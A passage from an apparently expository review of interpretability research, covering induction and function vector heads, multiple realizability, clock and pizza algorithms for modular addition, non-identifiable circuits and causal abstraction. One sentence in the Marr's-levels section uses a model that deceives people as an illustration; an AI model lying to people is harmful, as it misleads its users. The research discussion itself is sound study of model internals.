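Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they ran the model on 50 random tokens r₁, r₂, … r₅₀ followed by the same tokens again:

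induction score = average over i of the attention from the second rᵢ to the first rᵢ₊₁

The score is an average over 1,000 random sequences. A score of 1 would mean that the head always puts all its attention on the token that followed the current token's first occurrence.

For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the task:

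function vector score = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement)

For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "dirty" from 2% to 10%, the head would score 0.08 on that prompt. The induction score does not measure what a head writes, and the function vector score does not measure where it attends.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical head from either group ranked above 90–95% of all heads on the other score.

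They then ablated heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the two sets overlapped more and the difference between their effects shrank.

To separate the two groups, they repeated the ablations, but when removing induction heads they spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. They also measured the token-loss difference, Olsson and colleagues' comparison of loss at the 50th and 500th tokens.

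| Heads removed, with exclusion | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Similar to removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads | Large drop | Smaller, in the same models |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The gap between these effects grew with model size, while the gap between their effects on token-loss difference shrank.

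Testing on few-shot accuracy favors the function vector score, which already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas an induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using different tasks to score the heads and to test the ablations, but both sets consisted of few-shot tasks, so we should expect the function vector score to predict the ablation results better.

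### Copying and producing new answers

Yin and Steinhardt think their results differ from earlier ones mainly because "in-context learning" had come to mean two things. Their ablations support this, since the ranking of the two groups reversed when they changed what they measured, even though they chose each group by the same score as before.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the same idea by training two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one, they ignored errors on any token that copying could have predicted, meaning that token and the one before it had already appeared together earlier in the text. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the total, so copying unsurprisingly has a large influence on an average over ordinary text.

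The altered model became much worse at repeating random sequences, with accuracy 66% below the normal model's. Its token-loss difference also got worse during training. But it could still do few-shot tasks that require a new answer, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after examples with other capitals. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6% for the normal model.

Even in these tasks, the right answer sometimes appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so some of the normal model's success had evidently come from copying. In a shorter run, a third model, trained while ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens, copied about as well as the normal model. The altered model's poor copying therefore wasn't just due to having less to learn from.

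Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a first step towards the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because they divide their attention among more uses. Function vector heads still formed in Şahin and colleagues' altered model, so they don't require the usual sudden appearance of strong induction heads. But that model did develop some weaker induction heads, which may have been enough for function vector heads to form.

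### Blocking only the pattern

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) concluded in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that induction heads are essential for few-shot learning. They selected heads by prefix matching, which they acknowledged was only a proxy, and compared two interventions on them. One replaced a head's whole output with an average, and the other only stopped the head from attending to the positions that induction would pick out.

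In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences as "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. At the colon before a missing label, an induction head would look at whatever followed earlier colons, which was always a label. Crosbie and Shutova blocked that attention, along with similar links between labels and line breaks. With ten examples in the prompt, and chance at 50%, accuracy was as follows:

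| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 3% of heads by prefix matching ablated | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Only the induction pattern blocked in those heads | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Random 3% of heads ablated | 79.7% | 84.1% |

In Llama, blocking the pattern did nearly as much damage as ablating the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more. This is much better evidence than a heatmap because it shows that performance depends on where these heads attend. Blocking may have done more damage than ablation in InternLM2 because the attention weights must still sum to 1, so a blocked head copies something from the wrong place, while an ablated head contributes only its average.

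The experiment doesn't show what the heads do with the labels they attend to. An induction head would copy the label, but a function vector head might use the same labels to infer the task. The function vector heads that Todd and colleagues found attended mainly to the answers in the examples, so blocking this attention could disable either kind of head. Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function vector heads from their ablations, and Yin and Steinhardt think the loss of those heads explains much of the damage in earlier studies.

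The tasks also differ. The answer to Crosbie and Shutova's task is always "Foo" or "Bar". Both labels appear throughout the prompt, so a head could produce the answer by copying the right one. Many of the tasks Yin and Steinhardt used require a word that may not appear in the prompt. Induction heads could therefore matter a great deal for the first kind of task and very little for the second.

A high induction score doesn't guarantee that a head has a large effect. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This increased induction activity but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. They then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. Performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on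 ordinary text, where induction activity was weaker. Sabry and Belz think the added sequences spread induction over more heads, making each one less important.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Induction heads are scored by their attention on random tokens and function vector heads by their effects on few-shot answers, so comparing them changes both the measure and the task. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) measured both the attention patterns and the effects of heads for two kinds of copying, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

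Token induction heads copy the next token. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the model splits that word into several tokens. To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts in which random tokens came before a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appeared again, followed by "w". They took a head's output at the position just before this second "w" and patched it into a run whose first half was different. If the probability of "ax" rose, the head had probably carried information about the whole word, because a head that copied only the next token would have raised the probability of "w" instead.

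Token heads tended to attend to the next token and concept heads to the end of the next word. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between the attention score and the effect score was 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. Squaring these correlations shows that attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in effects between heads for token copying and 19% for concept copying.

By contrast, the effect scores for the two kinds of copying were not correlated, and few heads ranked near the top for both. This suggests that much of the disagreement about induction heads comes from the choice of behaviour, as Yin and Steinhardt argue. But pattern and effect agreed only partly even when they measured the same behaviour, so a substantial part of the disagreement also comes from the choice between them. The experiment may understate that part, because Feucht and colleagues weighted attention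 by the length of the vector the head moved, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, and raw attention patterns might agree less well with effects.

A test on random tokens can't show that a head copies meanings, because random tokens don't form meaningful words. Some concept heads still had next-token attention scores of up to 0.20, so a researcher using the standard test could have mistaken them for weak token-copying heads.

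Ablations confirmed that the two kinds of head have different functions. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b did worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. Neither ablation stopped it from copying lists of English words, which it can do using either kind of head, so someone who tested only that task might have concluded that neither kind mattered.

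Feucht and colleagues showed the difference most clearly when they removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat whole sentences. The model paraphrased them instead, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression meant to do the same thing.

Concept heads also have a different role from function vector heads, though the two kinds overlap. In both Llama models, the head that ranked first for concept copying also ranked first by function vector score. To distinguish the roles, Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's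 meaning. Both interventions change the answer, so a score that measured only whether the original answer became less likely would not distinguish them.

### Heads chosen by what they represent

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, selected heads without using attention patterns or effects. They wanted to know whether models represent a relation such as "opposite of" the same way regardless of prompt format. They studied seven relations in four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

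They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar for prompts about the same relation, whatever their format. They also ranked the heads by effect, using activation patching much as Todd and colleagues had done. In each model, no head was in the top five of both rankings, and between zero and four heads were in the top 20 of both.

The heads with the largest effects turned out to depend on format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from open and multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues then made "concept vectors" by adding up the outputs of the heads that represented relations consistently. (These are not the concept induction heads above, which Feucht and colleagues chose by their effects.)

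The prompts used to compare the vectors mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French. With the query "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the French word and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. A function vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions made the beginnings of French opposites more likely, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of the opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same three question types all raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points.

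That example is unusually favourable to concept vectors, which generally had smaller effects than function vectors from the matching format. Concept vectors also did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem able to strengthen a relation that is already active in the model but not to introduce one.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors might detect the relation and pass it to the function vector heads, which then produce the answer. Alternatively, they might be a separate backup that normally contributes little. Patching them has no clear effect in ordinary few-shot prompts, which fits the backup role better, since patching a detector should also change what later heads do. But the patching changed only one head at a time, and several detectors might do the same job. Removing the function vector heads would help to decide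 between the two roles, because a backup should then contribute more to the answer, while detectors that work only through those heads should have no effect.

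## Multiple realizability, in argument and in trained networks

The behavioural definition of an induction head leaves open how the head finds the token it copies, and different heads may find it in different ways. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the possibility that different structures carry out the same function. They have long used it to argue that psychologists can explain the mind without studying the brain. If that argument works, it should apply to language models too, and researchers could explain what components do without tracing their weights.

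### From octopuses to independent sciences

The argument has three steps:

1. Different structures can perform the same function.
2. So a functional kind, such as pain or money, is not the same thing as any structural kind.
3. So researchers can explain functions without studying the structures that perform them.

Step 1 goes back to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, which he reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argued against identity theory, the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, as water is H₂O. On that view, every creature in pain must be in the same type of brain state. But an octopus can presumably feel pain or hunger, and its brain anatomy is very different from a mammal's. Putnam argued that even one psychological state with different physical bases in octopuses and mammals would refute the theory. He proposed defining mental states by their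 functional roles instead, much as we can define a program by what it does and run it on different computers.

Fodor (1974) applied multiple realizability to all the "special sciences", meaning every science except physics. Economists, for example, have generalisations about exchanges of money. People have exchanged money by handing over strings of shell beads or dollar bills, and by signing cheques. No category in physics covers exactly these events, but monetary exchange is still a real and useful kind in economics.

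Step 3 matters most for interpretability, though people seldom state it outright. Lawrence Shapiro called it the "great promise" of functionalism, that we could investigate minds without having to understand the brains and bodies that implement them.

### Objections to the first two steps

Shapiro argued in 2000 that two structures are different realizers of a function only if they differ in the properties that help to perform it. Steel and aluminium corkscrews that remove corks in the same way are therefore not different realizers. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two hinged arms would count, because they pull the cork by different means. But the more two realizers differ in such ways, the less a theory covering both can include beyond the function itself.

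Some well-known examples of multiple realization look weaker by this standard. In one experiment, researchers rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the brain area that normally processes sound, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Shapiro pointed out that they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, so the function was not quite the same. He also noted that the area had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual area, so the structures were less different than they seemed.

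William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brain states. We call both a person and an octopus hungry despite many differences in their behaviour, but we call their brain states different because of fine anatomical details. If we described mental states and brain states in equal detail, we might no longer find the same mental state paired with different brain states. Bechtel and Mundale also noted that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function, which lets them recognise the same area in different species.

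McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this works less well for artificial systems. (Sam McGrath is a philosopher, not the McGrath who studied self-repair.) A neural network shares no anatomy with a brain, so it could have a "prefrontal cortex" only if the term meant any part that does what the prefrontal cortex does. Brain areas would then be functional kinds that different structures can realize, which is what Putnam and Fodor claimed about mental states.

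Jaegwon Kim accepted in 1992 that functional kinds can have many realizers, but thought this made them unsuitable for science. His example was jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we test a generalisation about jade on a thousand samples that all happen to be jadeite, we learn little about nephrite. If pain is like jade, we may learn little about pain in octopuses from evidence about human pain, and scientists should study the two separately.

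The term "induction head" may have the same problem, since findings about the two-head circuit may not apply to every head that passes the behavioural test. Defenders of Fodor's view can reply that some generalisations hold across different realizers. Researchers can find out whether a particular one does by testing it on more than one kind of realizer.

Multiple realizability also has less force against explanations of single events. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates the reductionist claim that physics can explain every individual event that a higher-level science can explain from the reductionist claim that physics can explain every higher-level law. Each particular pain has only one realizer, even if pain in general has many, and the same is true of one model's answer to one prompt.

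### Two kinds of autonomy

McGrath and Russin argue that step 3 fails even if steps 1 and 2 hold. They distinguish two senses in which psychology could be autonomous. *Ontological* autonomy means that psychological kinds are real and are not identical to brain kinds. *Methodological* autonomy means that psychologists can and should study those kinds without looking at the brain. Multiple realizability supports the ontological claim. It doesn't support the methodological claim, because the brain can contain clues that help people make discoveries about psychology even if many other things could do the same job.

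Chess illustrates multiple realizability. People play it with wooden pieces and on screens, and could play it with coconuts on a beach. A pawn is defined by how it may move, not by its shape or material, so "pawn" is a functional kind with many realizers. Someone studying how to use pawns well can also ignore what they look like, but that is because we already know the rules.

Someone who has to work out the rules of chess by watching a game can see that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move the same way. This clue is useful even though a set made of coconuts might not offer it.

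Interpretability researchers are in the position of the person who doesn't know the rules. They know what output a network gives for each input, but not which steps produce it. Examining its weights can suggest steps that nobody would have guessed, as it did with the Fourier method for modular addition.

Step 3 also appears in an older argument against neural networks. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic rules that psychologists were already studying, so the details of the networks would be irrelevant to psychology. McGrath and Russin answer that psychological theories usually leave many questions unanswered. If a language model were found to build grammatical structures, that would support existing theories of syntax. But studying the model could also show which operations it uses to build them, and whether it could learn those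 operations from data alone.

Bechtel and Mundale used the same inference in reverse. They argued that if mental states had many realizers, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. They showed that neuroscience had contributed a great deal to theories of vision, and concluded that mental states don't have many realizers. McGrath and Russin accept the historical evidence but reject the conclusion, because a function can have many realizers and still be easier to understand by studying one of them.

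This shows only that structure can be relevant. McGrath and Russin say there may be other reasons to study minds from the top down, and an unreadable structure would not be useful.

### Adding numbers on a clock face

In modular addition, sums wrap around, so 8 + 10 = 6 on a 12-hour clock. It is a convenient way to test step 1 because researchers can train many networks on exactly the same function. Neel Nanda and colleagues had used the weights of a small transformer to work out how it performed such sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks use a different algorithm.

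Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. In the clock algorithm, the network then adds their angles. The number 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°, which add up to 180°, the position of 6. For 8 and 10, the angles are 240° and 300°, which add up to 540°. That is one full turn plus 180°, so the answer is again 6.

In the pizza algorithm, the network instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies between the centre and 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies between the centre and 9. Since 3 and 9 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 6 are on this line too. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line. The points closest to a line form two opposite pizza slices, and the network only has to detect which pair of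 slices the midpoint is in.

This method fails for numbers that are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the answers are 6 and 8. The formulas for the logit of a possible answer c show the same weakness. Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a clock:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

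The formulas differ only in the extra factor for the pizza, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. When c is the right answer, the other factor is 1, which gives these logits:

| Sum | Clock's logit for 6 | Pizza's logit for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 12 + 6 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithms also need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs an average and an absolute value, which an MLP layer can compute easily.

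Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave the same fixed attention to both numbers. To tell the algorithms apart, they scored each network by how much the right answer's logit varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, relative to how much it varied across all pairs. A score near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

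When the fixed-attention network was restricted to one of its circles at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. The circles arrange the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. For example, two numbers that are 29 apart are almost opposite on a circle where consecutive numbers are one step apart, but they are neighbours on a circle where consecutive numbers are two steps apart.

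Whether these algorithms have the same function depends on how detailed the description of the function is. With enough circles, both networks give the right answers, but their logits differ, so a description of their effects that included logits would distinguish them.

### Two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether clock and pizza networks are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they treat both as versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points. Programs that store the points differently will have different machine code but still use the same search method.

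Their abstract algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split in this way, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks use an approximate version. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers close together on that group's circle, and the groups together favour a single number.

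Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and looked at the inputs to groups of neurons just after the attention layer. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. We would expect a disc if both networks average the two numbers, as in the pizza algorithm, whereas adding angles, as in the clock algorithm, would put the points on a circle. They found the same similarity between the two designs in hundreds of newly trained networks.

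A different kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same general solution, because the torus can be flattened into the disc.

This is good evidence that the two designs are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, at least in what their neurons take as input. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 remains, but it may be a difference of degree, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neurons in clock networks also respond more strongly when the two numbers are close together.

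Shapiro's question applies here, because the answer depends on which differences matter. The abstract algorithm may be enough to explain how networks can add. But it leaves out how strongly a particular network's logits depend on the distance between the numbers, which we need to know to predict which sums that network is most likely to get wrong.

### Many explanations of one small network

The dispute about clocks and pizzas concerns different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests even for a single network. If so, they call that explanation "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics.

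The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. The network was small enough for the researchers to list possible explanations exhaustively and test each one.

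They first looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest could still compute XOR on its own. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

An invented example shows how one neuron can have more than one interpretation:

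| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Counts as 1 if above 0.3 | Counts as 1 if above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cutoff and AND with the higher one. An interpretation also has to fit the neurons before and after the neuron, but a typical circuit still had hundreds of possible interpretations.

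Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To pass, the network had to respond as the algorithm did whenever they changed one of those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew with network size. When the hidden layers were enlarged from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training the same network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

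They could not search larger networks exhaustively, but they trained one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit for the whole network could therefore continue through those layers in at least 3,209 ways.

These results are a problem for the tests, but they are not evidence of multiple realizability. Putnam's argument requires two systems with different structures and the same function, whereas all 45,543 interpretations here are of one network with one set of weights. Some of the circuits probably exist because the network has more neurons than it needs, so different subsets can do the job alone, which would be a fact about its structure. But when two interpretations of the same circuit differ only in where they put a cutoff, it isn't clear that anything about the network makes one of them right.

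Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Having several explanations may be harmless if we only need them to predict and control the network. But someone who reports finding "the" algorithm is claiming more than these tests can support.

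### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the kind of copying that induction heads do. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model should then output the target word.

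Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. They divided words into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training text, and used words from only one band in each prompt. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. For each model and condition, they generated three sets of prompts and extracted one circuit from each set, for a total of 75.

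An algorithm called ACDC found each circuit. It starts with every connection between the model's components and tests each one by replacing the value it carries with the value from a prompt without the repetition. If the output barely changes, the algorithm removes the connection. The resulting circuits contained about 31% of the connections in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. In the four models above 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

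The results seemed to show that models process rare and common words differently. In all five models, circuits for the same frequency band shared slightly more connections than circuits for different bands did. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones.

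But circuits from the same band differed greatly. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Repeating the extraction with new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. Only 1–2% of the connections unique to one condition appeared in all three extractions for that condition.

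Makou and colleagues then tested which connections mattered. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those found in all five recovered only 67% in the second-smallest model and 14% in the largest. Those found in only one condition could not do the task at all by themselves.

They also took the core found in all five conditions and added the connections they had labelled as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. These gains are as large as the gap between the core and the full circuits, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that connections from only one condition add almost nothing. The added set may instead have included everything in the band's circuit outside the core.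 Either way, the additions helped all the bands nearly equally.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the original band. It disappeared when the researchers ablated the other connections with zeros, so they concluded that the advantage came from the ablation method. But the three largest models could hardly do the task under this harsher ablation, which left little advantage to measure and weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

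Makou and colleagues call the overall pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised for particular words, but their performance doesn't reliably show it. They found one real effect of word frequency, which was that the models reached their answers in later layers when the words were rare.

### Why coarser tests hide the problem

Researchers often test a circuit at the level of components instead of individual connections. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit includes two of them, the coarser test leaves all 50 working. The circuit can then pass with help from connections outside it.

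Makou and colleagues tested the core found in all five conditions in two ways, one that kept only the core's own connections and a coarser one. Accuracy was 22 points higher on the coarser test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. In the largest model, that meant a rise from about 12% to about 97%, which made a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

The choice of test therefore affects what we conclude about structure. Two circuits may look the same and work equally well when we describe them as lists of heads and MLP layers, yet they may share less than half of their connections, and one may be missing connections that the task requires.

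### A check on tasks known to differ

The tests might have missed real differences between bands, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to use. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came next. Under the other, it had to give the final token's partner from a memorised table and ignore the tokens in between.

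Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP layers did the reverse. The two rules therefore depended on different components in those six models.

Two circuits for the same rule shared about 79% of their connections and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules shared about 21%, and a circuit for one rule scored only 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would score 50%. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

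Makou and colleagues also repeated their main tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are". Connections labelled as specific to one band again helped other bands almost as much, producing 94–99% of the original gain. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage, of 1.9 points, for circuits on their own band.

### Different mechanisms or different samples of one

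The check with two rules is limited because the rules require different answers, so a circuit for one naturally fails on the other. If a model instead copied rare and common words by different steps, both circuits would still be copying, and each might work on the other's words. A transfer test shows whether a circuit performs the task on new inputs, but it can't rule out two algorithms for the same task.

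Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the patched vector at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they report this for the layer where patching worked best, usually near the end of the model, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the vector may contain little more than the answer, so it could be interchangeable even if the model had found the answer in different ways.

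The weights provide better evidence for a single mechanism. Heads that showed the induction pattern on this task were concentrated in the core found in all five conditions, and in the largest model the core included all 25 of them. These heads were also more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers were. This is the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues described, and the model seems to use it for both rare and common words.

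That leaves the question of why the circuits differed. Makou and colleagues consider three explanations, which could all be true:

- **Noisy extraction:** ACDC gives different results when researchers run it on a new sample of prompts.
- **Several sufficient circuits:** more than one small set of connections can reproduce the behaviour.
- **Several routes in the model:** the model itself can perform the task by independent routes.

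Their results directly support both noisy extraction and the existence of several sufficient circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so when either of two connections would be enough, it can remove the first one it tests and keep the other. A small change in the prompts can change which connection it keeps. Self-repair can similarly hide a component's importance when another component takes over its function.

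The evidence for independent routes is weaker. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. So no model had a complete backup route outside the removed circuit. A model could still have several overlapping routes, but to test for them, researchers would have to ablate connections from several circuits in combination.

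"Different samples of one mechanism" is the better description of these circuits. But Makou and colleagues studied only one family of models, and they didn't test whether bands differ in the features inside a component or in the positions at which a connection is used.

Induction heads that match passages of different lengths are a better candidate for multiple realizability. Kissane and colleagues compared two such heads in GPT-2 Small. When a passage repeats exactly, both kinds attend to the same place and copy the same token, so the standard test does not distinguish them. But they perform different functions when a passage repeats only partially.

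## Causal abstraction: describing the algorithm

An explanation that describes a network's algorithm can be more detailed than a list of its outputs and less detailed than its weights. Some researchers think this is the right level of detail for interpretability, and they have developed a way to test whether a network follows a given algorithm.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it represents the prices in some notation and follows certain steps to add them. For example, it might use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry. At the implementation level, gears or silicon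 circuits carry out those steps. For a model that deceives people, a computational explanation would cover when it lies, an algorithmic one how it represents the truth and decides whether to tell it, and an implementation-level one which heads and layers are responsible. A description of the algorithm is still structural, but it leaves out the implementation.

### Matching interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities such as a running total.

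An alignment connects the two. It gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. It ignores any network variables left over. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network L under this alignment if the following holds for every intervention i that sets whole groups and has a translation:

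τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. A researcher can either intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it, and get the same values.

Many settings of the activations have no translation, because no input produces them. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, which patch activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the model's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match.

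### Adding three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a partial sum, S = x + y, and then adds z. If so, some group of neurons should hold S. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. If we replace those neurons' state with their state on (4, 5, 6), S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

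Other algorithms give the same sums on every ordinary input. The network might start with y + z or x + z, or these neurons might already hold the total. The table shows what each possibility predicts for the base (1, 2, 3) and two sources.

| What the neurons hold | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 12 |
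| x + y + z | 15 | 14 |

The source (4, 5, 6) is a poor choice for telling the partial sums apart because each of its digits is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two raises the total by 6. The source (2, 4, 8) separates all four. If the network answers 9, the neurons behave as if they hold x + y, and the claim that they hold y + z fails. To confirm the hypothesis fully, a researcher would have to check all million pairs of inputs. Rejecting the rival algorithm altogether would also require checking that no other neurons hold y + z.

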